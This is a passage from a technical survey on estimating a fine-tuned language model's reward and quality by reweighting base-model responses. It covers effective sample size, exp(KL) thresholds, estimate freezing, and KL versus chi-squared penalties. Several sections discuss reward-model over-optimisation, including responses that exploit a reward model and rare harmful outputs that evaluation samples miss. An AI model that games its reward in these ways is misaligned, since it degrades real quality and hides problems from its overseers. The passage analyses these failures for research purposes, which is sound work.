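The plain estimator gets none of this benefit, and its standard error at the same settings is about 0.07. The gain also depends on the base model's mean reward, whose standard error of 0.0029 is larger than that of the fine-tuned model's mean reward. Quantile rewards avoid this added error because their mean under the base model is one half by construction.

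### Normal rewards

For normal base rewards with mean 0 and variance 1, the earlier formulas give a fine-tuned mean of δ and E[w²] = exp(δ²). The tilt of size 2δ has mean 2δ and variance 1, so (r − m)² averages 1 + δ² and

variance of the estimated mean reward = exp(δ²)(1 + δ²)/n

The noise now matters less than the rewards themselves, since it contributes σ² where they contribute 1 + δ².

| Rewards, n = 10,000 | Gain in trained reward | Standard error, fine-tuned mean reward | Added by outcome noise, σ = 0.5 |
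|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, δ = 10 | 0.40 | 0.0016 | 0.011 |
| Uniform, δ = 100 | 0.49 | 0.0005 | 0.035 |
| Normal, δ = 1 | 1 | 0.023 | 0.008 |
| Normal, δ = 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.037 |
| Normal, δ = 3 | 3 | 2.8 | 0.45 |

The difference arises because uniform rewards have a maximum and normal rewards do not. With uniform rewards, the responses that matter all have rewards within about 1/δ of each other, so errors in their relative frequencies have little effect on the estimate. With normal rewards, the responses missing from the sample score well above those in it. A self-normalised estimate is a weighted average of the sampled rewards, so it can never exceed the largest of them, which is typically about 3.9 for 10,000 normal draws. At δ = 5 the true mean is 5, so the estimate will usually be at least 1.1 too low. The large-sample formula no longer describes the error usefully at that point.

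### Over-optimisation in the 2022 experiments

The measured outcome can stall or fall while the trained reward keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation. Even a perfect estimate of the trained reward may therefore be of little use.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared the trained reward with a measured outcome, using models from the GPT-3 family. Human labels were too expensive, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measured outcome and called them gold rewards. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold reward as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a language model against each smaller reward model, using best-of-N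 or reinforcement learning, and tracked both that model's score and the gold reward.

The gold reward rose at first and later declined. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves:

best-of-N: gold gain = d(c₁ − c₂d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(c₁ − c₂ log d)

The coefficients depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-N curve is a parabola in d that peaks at d = c₁/(2c₂) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. This form was chosen using data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger reward models had a smaller c₂, so their gold reward declined less.

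In these experiments, the gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. Reinforcement learning also required a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar improvement, so the KL divergence at which one method peaks is not a safe limit for the other.

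Some shortfall is expected even when nothing goes badly wrong. Suppose the trained reward is quality plus an independent error. Then exp(δ × reward) factors into one term for quality and one for the error, so the tilt acts on quality as if the error did not exist. If both are normally distributed, quality rises by δ times its own variance, while the reward rises by δ times the sum of the two variances. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. This effect makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the trained reward but cannot make it fall. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer helps.

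### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

The 2022 study found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They conclude that the achievable gain grows like the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller.

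Their theory treats gold rewards as independent normal draws. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and contain no information about the rest, so the best any policy can do is choose the best of those 2M. The expected maximum of k standard normal draws is at most √(2 log k), which explains the log M. The KL limit is the one that already applies to normal rewards, √(2KL) standard deviations. Moving further than about log M nats therefore gains nothing, and doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats more. (The full theorem counts only the responses that are relevant to a prompt.)

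Without label noise, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward, but for the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well as its square root. The fits cover only the height of the peak, not how quickly the gold reward falls after it.

For exponential tilts, Aouad and colleagues reweighted the gold rewards in pools of 8,192 base responses, one pool for each of 128 prompts, without training any models. The calculation would be exact if each pool were the whole base model. But the KL divergence within a pool cannot exceed log 8,192, about 9 nats, and the result omits any high-reward response that the pool lacks. Averaging over prompts reduces the random error but not this bias.

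The evidence on how model size affects over-optimisation is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) contrasts this with a later finding that a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. That finding came from direct alignment, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

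Collecting new labels and retraining the reward model along the way delays the decline. The fitted curve for reinforcement learning implies that splitting the same distance into k rounds adds c₂·d·log k to the final gold reward, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes diminishing gains from retraining and reports over-optimisation across alignment methods and model sizes. Aminian and colleagues select less aggressively, choosing randomly among N candidates with probabilities proportional to exp(δ × reward) instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. This reduces over-optimisation, especially when the reward model is poor.

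A large KL divergence does not by itself cause over-optimisation. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a reward model designed to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses. Training against it without a KL penalty gave better results than training with one, even though the model moved far from its base. With an ordinary reward model, removing the penalty made the results much worse. Even when a pessimistic reward prevents over-optimisation, a large KL divergence still makes it hard to confirm the improvement from old responses.

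Reward errors can also hold back training without over-optimisation. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can stall near a bad response if that response's reward is above the current average but below the best response's reward. The exact tilt cannot stall, because it depends on the rewards and not on the path of training. An estimate from base responses may therefore predict a gain that real training never reaches.

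### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues argue that a KL penalty cannot be relied on to prevent over-optimisation when the errors in the reward have a heavy tail, meaning one that decays more slowly than any exponential. (Hsu and colleagues use the term differently: their heavy tail belongs to a bounded reward with many responses near the maximum, which is the easy case for reweighting.)

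The proof constructs a policy that raises the total probability of rewards above a high threshold t to c/t, and otherwise keeps the base model's proportions. The mean reward rises by about c or more, because a probability of c/t moves to rewards of at least t. If F(t) is the base probability of exceeding t, the KL divergence is about

(c/t) · log(c / (t·F(t)))

As the threshold t rises, the required KL divergence from the base model approaches a positive constant for an exponential tail, because log(1/F(t)) grows in proportion to t. For a heavy tail, the divergence approaches zero because log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t.

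For example, let F(t) = 1/t³ for t above 1, and let c = 1. At t = 1,000, the policy raises the probability of exceeding the threshold from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The mean reward rises by 1.5, and the KL divergence is only 0.013 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the mean reward rises by the same amount with a KL divergence of 0.00003 nats. If these extreme rewards are errors, quality barely changes, because almost all responses are the same as before.

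Reweighting would miss this. E[w²] is about 1,000 in the first case and a million in the second, but a sample of 10,000 base responses would almost certainly include none above the threshold. All the weights in the sample would then be equal, and the estimated gain in reward would be 0 instead of 1.5. But for a measured outcome between 0 and 1, the missing responses could change the mean by at most 0.001. The trained reward is therefore harder to estimate than the measured outcome here, the reverse of the uniform case.

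The proof shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say that the result depends on how training proceeds, and that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents this failure. They also prove that weakening the penalty raises quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit.

That result requires errors to be independent of quality. In a variant they describe, quality is standard normal, and errors with a standard deviation of 2 affect only responses within one standard deviation of average quality. The highest rewards then go mostly to these responses when their errors are large and positive, and extreme selection cannot raise quality by more than one standard deviation. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between errors and quality explains the decline in the 2022 experiments, because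 the reward models they tested appeared light-tailed. The highest-reward text their search found had a log probability of about −1,340 under the base model. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats from the base model and raise the mean reward by only about 0.02.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how heavy-tailed rewards affect training. They first created heavy tails by raising the absolute value of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking. The measured outcome was the score from a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, the outcome rose and then collapsed while the trained reward generally kept increasing. In a second experiment, a model learned to produce token sequences that exploited weaknesses in a reward model.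 The rewards were heavy-tailed without any transformation, and the outcome again rose and then fell under a KL penalty.

The outcome was much more stable when a Rényi divergence replaced KL. Rényi divergence is a related measure that penalises large probability ratios more heavily as its order increases. At order 2 it equals log E[w²], so keeping it below ε guarantees an effective sample size of at least n·exp(−ε). But the comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the same penalty coefficient restrains the model more at higher orders.

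### A noisy estimate and an irrelevant one

An estimate can fail because it is too noisy or because it measures the wrong quantity, however precisely. The uniform example shows both problems if we also suppose that quality equals the reward, except that the top 1% of responses exploit the reward model and are worthless.

| | Base model | δ = 10 | δ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean trained reward | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
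| Mean quality | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

At δ = 100, a developer who scores 10,000 old responses gets an accurate estimate of the trained reward, 0.99 with a standard error of 0.0005. The developer can't tell from this estimate that the model has become worse than its base, and scoring a million more responses would only make the estimate more precise.

If experts rate all 10,000 responses, reweighting their ratings gives an estimate of 0.36 with a standard error of 0.03, which is precise enough to detect the decline. If they rate only 500 randomly chosen responses, the sample contains only about five of the worthless ones. The standard error is then 0.13, and the result could easily be mistaken for no change. Rating more responses would solve this problem, but computing more reward scores would not help.

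The developer can also choose which responses to rate. All 10,000 already have reward scores, so their weights can be calculated before anyone rates them. Drawing 500 times from the pool in proportion to weight and taking a simple average of the ratings gives a standard error of about 0.036, nearly as low as rating the entire pool would give. This works only if the pool contains the responses that the fine-tuned model tends to produce.

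## General theorems on the sample size that reweighting needs

As a first approximation, a fixed sample of the base model's responses must contain exp(KL) responses to include the kinds that the fine-tuned model tends to produce. That is 7 responses at a KL divergence of 2 nats and 22,000 at 10 nats. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved this for importance sampling in general. The approximation is good when the fine-tuned model's responses all have similar log weights, but can be very poor otherwise.

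### The exp(KL) theorem

The KL divergence is the average log weight of the fine-tuned model's responses, so a typical response has a weight of around exp(KL). The base model produces responses like it about exp(KL) times less often than the fine-tuned model does, so a sample of far fewer than exp(KL) base-model responses will probably contain none of them.

The theorem makes this precise with a margin of t nats. Suppose first that n = exp(KL + t). For any quantity between 0 and 1, the plain estimator's expected error is then at most

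exp(−t/4) + 2 · P(log w > KL + t/2)

where P is a probability under the fine-tuned model. (For unbounded quantities, the theorem has the square root of P.) Now suppose that n = exp(KL − t). The average weight in the sample should be 1, but the probability that it reaches even one half is at most

exp(−t/2) + 2 · P(log w ≤ KL − t/2)

Both bounds are small only if t is large and the log weight rarely strays more than t/2 from its mean.

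The proof of the first bound splits the responses at a cut-off weight, a = exp(KL + t/2). Leaving out the responses above the cut-off changes the true value by at most P(log w > KL + t/2) and the estimate by at most the same amount on average, which explains the factor of 2. Among the remaining responses, no weight exceeds a and the mean weight is at most 1, so the mean squared weight is at most a. The standard error is therefore at most √(a/n) = exp(−t/4).

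For the second bound, the cut-off is a = exp(KL − t/2). Because weights average 1 under the base model, at most a fraction 1/a of base responses can have weights above a. The chance that n draws include such a response is at most n/a = exp(−t/2). If they include none, every response in the sample has a weight of at most a. The fine-tuned model rarely produces such responses, so the sample's average weight is usually far below 1.

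Self-normalising does not avoid the problem. The share of the fine-tuned model's responses with weights below the second cut-off is close to 0. But a sample that is too small usually contains only such responses, and the self-normalised estimate of their share is then exactly 1.

The theorem locates a threshold but gives loose error bounds. Even with 163,000 × exp(KL) responses, a margin of 12 nats, the first term of the upper bound is still 0.05. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of rare-event simulation, points out that this bound shrinks only like n^(−1/4), while the usual standard error shrinks like n^(−1/2). Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to find the best constants.

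How sharp the threshold is depends on the spread of the log weights. For an exponential tilt, log w = δr − κ(δ), so

standard deviation of log w = δ × (standard deviation of the reward after fine-tuning)

For uniform rewards and large δ, the standard deviation of the log weight under the fine-tuned model is about 1 nat, because the rewards themselves have a standard deviation of about 1/δ. For normal rewards it is δσ, or √(2KL), which keeps growing as δ increases. In a version of the theorem for exponential tilts, n is safely large when log n exceeds the KL divergence by several of these standard deviations.

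### Why the variance gives a larger number

Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the difference with two binomial distributions. Suppose that 100 independent checks each award a response one point. The base model passes each check half the time and the fine-tuned model 70% of the time. This is an exponential tilt, since every extra point multiplies the weight by 7/3. The two calculations are

KL = 100 × (0.7 log 1.4 + 0.3 log 0.6) = 8.2 nats, and exp(KL) ≈ 3,700

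E[w²] = (0.7²/0.5 + 0.3²/0.5)^100 = 1.16^100 ≈ 2.8 million

An effective sample size of 1 would therefore take 2.8 million responses, 750 times as many as exp(KL).

As with normal rewards, the gap comes from the scores that dominate at twice the tilt, which here are around 84. About one fine-tuned response in a thousand scores that high, compared with about one base response in a trillion. These responses dominate the variance, but leaving them out would change the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 by about 0.001.

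Even 3,700 responses may still be too few for a reliable estimate. The log weight has a standard deviation of 3.9 nats, so one standard deviation either side of the threshold spans about 77 to about 180,000 responses. Chatterjee and Diaconis simulated this example with up to a million draws. The standard error calculated from the sample stayed fairly small throughout, even where the estimate was wrong.

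### The weights that a sample of n cannot reach

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average log weight with an exact condition. In a sequence of problems where the distributions and the sample size may both change, the average weight in the sample converges to 1 if and only if w/n, the weight of a response from the fine-tuned model divided by the sample size, converges to zero. This condition depends on the whole distribution of weights, so it reflects a minority of very large weights that the average log weight can obscure.

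Part of the reasoning also works for a single sample. If a share q of the fine-tuned model's responses have weights above n, the base model produces such responses with a total probability below q/n. A sample of n draws from the base model therefore contains fewer than q of them on average, and usually contains none.

The unreachable share can differ between cases that have the same exp(KL). At a KL divergence of 3.62 nats, exp(KL) is 37 whatever the reward distribution. With 10,000 base responses, the unreachable share is zero for uniform rewards, because no weight exceeds 100. It is 1.9% for normal rewards and 13% for rewards with an exponential upper tail. Reducing that 13% to 1% would take about 15 billion responses.

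Reweighting can still work when the weights have infinite variance. Beh and colleagues prove that if the KL divergence stays bounded, the average weight converges to 1 however slowly the sample size n grows. With an exponential tail, E[w²] first becomes infinite at a KL divergence of only 0.31 nats. Reweighting still works there, but its error shrinks more slowly than usual.

### Necessary sample sizes

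Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derives similar thresholds from the limit on how uneven n weights can be. If the weights are scaled to average 1, their KL divergence from equal weights is at most log n and their mean square is at most n. Both reach their maximum when one response has all the weight. A sample therefore cannot reproduce a true KL divergence well above log n, or a true E[w²] well above n. If n is too small, then with probability at least one half, either the average weight is too high or the sample's estimate of the divergence is wrong.

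For a standard normal distribution shifted by δ = 3, Sanz-Alonso's KL condition requires at least 50 draws at tolerances of 0.1. The condition based on E[w²] requires about 6,700 by the exact formula. The paper's table lists only about 1,000 because that column comes from a simulation with 100 million draws. E[w²] depends on draws around 6 standard deviations above the mean, and a simulation of that size has only about a 10% chance of including any draw above that level.

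The number 50 applies to estimating a quantity between 0 and 1, while estimating E[w²] itself requires 6,700 draws. A sample's effective size can therefore be measured from the sample itself only if the true value is at least about 1. When the true value is far below 1, the measured value is necessarily wrong.

### Where the thresholds agree

For uniform rewards at large δ, E[w²] is about δ/2 and exp(KL) is about δ/e, where e is 2.718. Hence

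E[w²] ≈ (e/2) · exp(KL) ≈ 1.36 · exp(KL)

Dividing n by E[w²] gives 2n/δ, and dividing n by exp(KL) gives 2.7n/δ. The n/δ rule therefore matches general sampling theory up to a constant factor.

For normal rewards, the effective sample size is n·exp(−2KL), which falls to 1 when KL = ½ log n. Under the exp(KL) theorem, reweighting breaks down near KL = log n, which is twice as large. With n = 10,000, exp(KL) equals n at 9.2 nats for every distribution, but the KL at which the effective sample size reaches 1 varies widely from one distribution to another.

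| Rewards, n = 10,000 | KL at which the effective size is 1 | Standard deviation of log w at KL = 9.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, fine-tuned model always passes | 9.2 | 0 |
| Uniform | 8.9 | 1.0 |
| Normal | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Exponential upper tail | 0.3 | 11.8 |

The thresholds are close when the log weights have little spread, and they differ more as the spread grows. For example, suppose the base model passes a pass/fail check with probability p. If the fine-tuned model always passes and every passing response has the same weight, 1/p, then E[w²] and exp(KL) both equal 1/p.

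For normal rewards, estimates worsen gradually between 4.6 and 9.2 nats, with no sharp limit at either value. The share of the fine-tuned model's responses with weights above n rises steadily from 6% to 50% over that range. At 4.6 nats the standard error formula is no longer useful, though a typical estimate is only somewhat too low. By 9.2 nats a typical estimate is badly wrong.

Li and colleagues find the same pattern when estimating the probability that a system with random forcing crosses a threshold, such as a given wave height. The standard method samples from a tilted distribution centred on the most likely way for the crossing to happen. As the noise gets weaker and the event rarer, the required sample size grows like one over the square root of the noise strength, whether they calculate it from the variance or from the KL divergence. If the boundary of the event is flat, the sample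 size calculated from the KL divergence is 2/e times the one calculated from the variance, which is exactly the ratio for uniform rewards. The cause is also the same, because the target distribution falls off exponentially from an edge while the sampling density stays nearly constant over the short range of that decay.

With a curved boundary, the gap widens, and the variance can become infinite while the KL divergence stays finite. In their simplest example, the target follows a standard normal distribution above some threshold, and the samples come from a normal distribution with half the variance. The sampling distribution's tail is too thin, so a few extremely rare draws have enormous weights.

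### Freezing

When a sample is too small, the estimate stops changing with δ rather than scattering widely around the truth. As δ grows, a self-normalised estimate levels off at the largest reward in the sample, however far the fine-tuned model moves.

The table follows a typical sample of 10,000 standard normal rewards, calculated by placing each of the top draws at about its median position.

| | δ = 2 | δ = 3 | δ = 4 | δ = 5 |
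|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL (nats) | 2 | 4.5 | 8 | 12.5 |
| True mean reward | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Estimated mean reward | 1.95 | 2.72 | 3.20 | 3.46 |
| Average weight (should be 1) | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Share of the largest weight | 3% | 12% | 27% | 43% |
| Measured effective size | 350 | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| True effective size | 183 | 1.2 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |

The true mean rises by 2 from δ = 3 to δ = 5, but the estimate rises by only 0.74. The highest reward in this sample is 3.8, so the estimate cannot exceed that at any δ. The large-sample formula gives a standard error of 2.8 at δ = 3, but the estimate typically falls short by about 0.3. Most of that standard error comes from rare samples that contain an extreme draw.

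Comparing the fine-tuned mean reward with the largest reward in the sample predicts where freezing sets in. For standard normal rewards, the largest of n draws is at most about √(2 log n) and the fine-tuned mean is δ. The mean therefore passes the largest draw at about δ = √(2 log n), where the KL divergence, δ²/2, equals log n. For uniform rewards, the largest of n draws averages n/(n + 1) and the fine-tuned mean is about 1 − 1/δ. These are equal at δ = n + 1, almost exactly where n/δ falls to 1.

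*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) describes the same failure for the probabilities of rare events. With too few samples, the estimate approaches the probability of a smaller event, the part of the original event that the sample can reach. The largest weight dominates the average, so the reweighted sample resembles the most extreme draw instead of the target. The estimate starts too low and rises towards the true value as the sample grows. An estimate that keeps rising as one adds base responses is therefore a warning sign that the sample is still too small.

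An estimate from a fixed sample usually understates the gain in the trained reward, but it can understate or overstate the gain in a measured outcome. It overstates the outcome gain if the responses missing from the sample are the ones that exploit the reward model.

### Why the measured effective size misleads

At δ = 3, the typical sample in the table has a measured effective size of 40 and a true one of 1.2. The measured value is too high because the true one depends on rewards near 6, and the sample has none above 3.8. Choi and Glynn explain why the measured variance has a similar problem. A sample can be large enough to include the draws that dominate the mean but too small to include those that dominate the squared weights. The measured variance is then temporarily small, and anyone who uses it to decide when to stop sampling will stop too early.

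Chatterjee and Diaconis prove more generally that, for any tolerance, there is a fixed sample size by which the measured variance will probably have fallen below that tolerance, whatever the two distributions are. Low measured variance therefore cannot be a sound test of whether the sample is large enough, because the sample size that reweighting needs has no upper limit. The result matters more in principle than in practice, because their bound on the fixed size is about 2 × 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1.

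Chatterjee and Diaconis propose instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and accepting the sample only if this average is below a threshold such as 1%. All four columns of the table fail this test. They prove that the average share must be small whenever reweighting works. A small average share also implies that reweighting works for many exponential tilts, but not in general. Their example of a distribution with one heavy point passes the test even though reweighting fails.

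*Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) lists two other alternatives to the usual formula. One is the inverse of the largest normalised weight, which gives 8 for the sample at δ = 3. The other is the perplexity of the weights, the exponential of their entropy, which Sanz-Alonso also recommends when E[w²] is infinite. All of these are calculated only from the weights in the sample, so none can detect a response that is missing from it.

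The weights can look nearly perfect even when the sample is missing responses that hold most of the target's probability. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) constructs a target with eight well-separated clusters and a sampler that covers only one of them, which holds 12.9% of the target's probability. The weights within that cluster are almost equal, so the measured effective size was at least 97.9% of n in every run, although the samples missed 87% of the target. Trained neural samplers that reached two of the eight clusters missed 78% to 87% of the target, but their measured effective size was still 91% to 97% of n. A sampler that scattered its draws badly would have had a lower measured value, because that makes the weights uneven.

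For a tilt of rewards between 0 and 1, the danger is limited while δ is well below log n. No weight can exceed e^δ, so at δ = 5, a group of responses that the base model produces once in 10,000 times can make up at most 1.5% of the fine-tuned model's output. At δ = 9.2, this limit is about 100%, so it no longer restricts the group's share.

Anyone who can compute both models' probabilities can also check the average of the true weights. Its expected value is 1, but the table shows it falling to 0.85 at δ = 3 and 0.16 at δ = 5 in a typical sample. A low average is evidence that the sample is missing important responses. The self-normalised estimator loses this information because dividing by the total weight forces the average to 1.

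### Long responses

Log weights and KL divergence between two networks both add up from token to token. A change of 0.01 nats per token is small, equivalent to shifting a 50–50 choice between two words to 57–43. Over 100 tokens it adds up to 1 nat, and the sample that reweighting needs, roughly exp(KL), is only about 3 responses. Over 1,000 tokens the total is 10 nats, which requires about 22,000 responses, and over 2,000 tokens it is 20 nats, which requires about 485 million.

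Chatterjee and Diaconis analyze a model of this kind, in which many independent two-way choices shift by the same amount. The KL divergence grows in proportion to the number of choices, but the standard deviation of the log weight grows only with the square root of that number. For 1,000 tokens at 0.01 nats each, the KL divergence is 10 nats and the standard deviation is about 4.5, so the band around 22,000 runs from about 250 responses to about 2 million. For 10,000 tokens, the KL divergence is 100 nats and the standard deviation is only 14. Greater length therefore makes the threshold sharper relative to the KL divergence, but also moves it far beyond any possible sample. Tokens in real text are not independent, and a change of style can shift many of them together, which would widen the band.

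Length has no such effect on the ideal tilt, whose weights depend only on the reward. The gain in reward is at least β × KL, so with rewards between 0 and 1 the ideal tilt's KL divergence is at most δ. A network trained at δ = 5 that has drifted 10 nats from its base has moved at least twice as far as the ideal tilt could. It may have picked up many small wording changes that don't increase the reward. Weighting old responses by exp(δ × reward) is unaffected by these changes and keeps the weights manageable, but it evaluates the ideal tilt rather than the trained network.

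### Few draws for each prompt

Developers often have many prompts and only a few responses to each. If they normalise the weights separately for each prompt, the sample size that matters is the number of responses per prompt, and adding prompts cannot make up for having too few responses to each.

Suppose that every prompt has 16 responses with standard normal rewards. The largest of 16 such rewards averages 1.77, so the expected value of the estimate cannot exceed 1.77, however many prompts are averaged. At δ = 3 the true mean is 3, but the estimate is only about 1.5. Going from a thousand prompts to a million would nearly eliminate the random error but leave the estimate at about half the true value, with a narrow confidence interval that would make it look convincing.

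Sampling more responses per prompt improves the estimate slowly. At δ = 3, the theorem's threshold is exp(4.5), or about 90 responses, but even the largest reward in a sample doesn't average 3 until the sample has about 450 responses. With 10,000 responses per prompt, the typical estimate is still 2.72.

Pooling across prompts can help if the true weights are known. The plain estimator is unbiased for every prompt, even with a single response, so averaging over prompts reduces its error. A thousand prompts with 16 responses each act more like one sample of 16,000 if the prompts have similar reward distributions. Computing the true weights requires Z for each prompt, or both models' probabilities for each response. Pooling doesn't solve the problem if Z is estimated from the same 16 responses, because the estimate will usually miss the rare high rewards that make up most of Z.

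Quantile rewards make Z known in advance and freezing less severe. The largest of 16 uniform rewards averages 0.94, and the fine-tuned model's mean reward stays below that until δ is about 17. At δ = 10 the true mean is 0.90, which an estimate from 16 responses can reach, though their effective sample size is only about 3.

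## What a KL penalty guarantees about coverage

The limit of e^δ on the weights, or exp(1/β) in terms of the penalty, applies only to the exact tilt of rewards between 0 and 1. A small KL divergence from the base model does not by itself limit the weights, and E[w²] can still be arbitrarily large. Only experiments can show how close real fine-tuned models come to the exact tilt.

### The largest weight of an exact tilt

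The limit holds because each weight is exp(r/β)/Z, where Z is an average of numbers that are all at least 1, and so is at least 1 itself. The limit is 2.7 at β = 1 but 22,000 at β = 0.1.

A weight comes near this limit only if Z is close to 1, which requires almost every base response to score close to 0 and top scores to be rarer than exp(−1/β). If a share p of the base responses gets the top reward, the largest weight is also at most 1/p, as with pass/fail rewards. At β = 0.1 and p = 1%, this lowers the limit from 22,000 to 100. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* that the largest weight therefore stays small when many responses tie for best, even as the penalty vanishes. For example, the largest weight is at most 2 if half of the base responses tie for best.

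Continuous rewards rarely tie, but responses near the top serve the same purpose. Let p now be the share of base responses whose reward is within β of the maximum. Each of them adds at least 1/e as much to Z as a response with the maximum reward would, so the largest weight is at most e/p. Since E[w²] can't exceed the largest weight,

effective sample size ≥ np/e

For uniform rewards, p equals β and this lower bound is 0.37n/δ, while the true value is about 2n/δ. The effective sample size is therefore of order n/δ whenever about 1/δ of the base responses score within 1/δ of the maximum, even if rewards aren't uniform. The maximum is the highest reward any possible response could get, but a sample shows only the highest reward drawn so far.

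### A small KL divergence with an enormous weight

Now take a policy that moves 1% of its probability to a single response with a base probability of 10⁻¹² and otherwise keeps the base model's proportions. That response has a weight of 10¹⁰, and every other response has a weight of 0.99. Then

KL = 0.01 · log(10¹⁰) + 0.99 · log(0.99) = 0.230 − 0.010 = 0.22 nats

E[w²] = 0.01²/10⁻¹² + 0.99² ≈ 10⁸

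The penalty for this move is only 0.022 at β = 0.1, because it grows with the logarithm of the weight rather than the weight itself. If every response has the same reward, the base model is optimal, and this policy's objective is 0.022 lower. Training can therefore end very close to the best possible value of the objective and still leave a weight of ten billion. In contrast, the exact tilt at β = 0.1 could not raise this response's probability above 2.2 × 10⁻⁸.

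A sample of 10,000 base responses has a one in 100 million chance of containing the response. In a sample without it, the measured effective sample size is 10,000, while the true value is 0.0001. The average of the true weights in that sample is 0.99, which is too close to 1 to suggest that anything is missing.

As with normal rewards, the variance greatly overstates the typical error. If the rare response has an outcome of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the plain estimator has a standard error of 100, nearly all of it from the one sample in 100 million that contains the response. In every other sample, missing the response shifts the estimated mean by at most about 0.01, whether or not the weights are normalised. An error of 0.01 can still matter, because the whole gain may be no larger. A dangerous response that users see once in a hundred times is also a serious problem, however little it moves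 the mean.

How much of a policy can hide from the sample in this way? Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, prove that for any policy and any a above e,

P(w ≥ a) ≤ KL / (log a − 1)

where P is the probability under the policy. The proof is short. KL equals the base model's average of w log w − w + 1, which is never negative and is at least w(log a − 1) wherever w ≥ a. Averaging w over the base responses with w ≥ a gives P(w ≥ a), and the result follows. With a = 10¹⁰ and 0.22 nats, the limit is 1.0%, so the example is almost as bad as the theorem permits.

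Setting a = n limits the share of responses that a sample of n will usually miss. With 10,000 responses and a KL divergence of 1 nat, that share is at most 12%. Guaranteeing at most 5% would take about 1.3 billion responses. When log weights are similar, the threshold is approximately exp(KL), or about 3 responses. Coverage can be much better in practice than the bound guarantees. Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task and compared them with the distribution that generated the training data. The KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to sequence length, but the share of high-weight sequences did not.

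When the weights are limited, a policy that comes close to the optimum on the objective also covers the optimum's responses. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this for policies whose probabilities all stay within a factor of exp(1/β) of the base model's. At β = 1, a shortfall of 0.01 guarantees that E[w²] is at most 1.09 when the policy's responses are reweighted to match the optimum. At β = 0.1, the bound for the same shortfall is about 50 million, which is too large to be useful.

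### Penalising chi-squared divergence

Some methods replace or supplement the KL penalty with a penalty on chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of the weights under the base model and equals E[w²] − 1. Limiting it directly limits the loss of effective sample size. Moving probability q to a response with base probability p adds roughly q²/p to the divergence, so a fixed limit allows q to be at most of order √p. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves this and shows that a fixed limit on KL allows far more, about 1/log(1/p). With p = 10⁻¹², a KL divergence of 1 nat allows q to reach 4.3%, while a chi-squared divergence of 1 allows one in a million.

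A further reason, from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), is that chi-squared divergence measures how well a reward model's accuracy carries over from the base model to a new policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error on the new policy's responses is at most √E[w²] times its root-mean-square error on base responses. If the root-mean-square error is 0.05 and E[w²] is 4, the average error is at most 0.1. For the policy with the ten-billion weight, the limit is 500, which is too large to be informative.

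The new penalty also changes the optimal policy. If the objective subtracts c times half the chi-squared divergence, the optimal weights are

w = max(0, 1 + (r − λ)/c)

where λ is whatever number makes the weights average 1. The weights grow linearly with the reward instead of exponentially, and with rewards between 0 and 1 none exceeds 1 + 1/c. (Huang and colleagues keep a KL term as well, so that no weight is exactly zero. Their method, which trains on preference pairs, needs this, and the upper limit still holds.) At c = 0.1 the largest weight is at most 11, so n responses have an effective sample size of at least n/11 whatever the reward distribution. The n/δ rule gives n/10 for an exponential tilt with β = 0.1, but only some reward distributions obey it.

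This guarantee has a drawback, which is easy to see with pass/fail rewards. Both coefficients in the table are 0.1, but that does not mean the penalties are equally strong.

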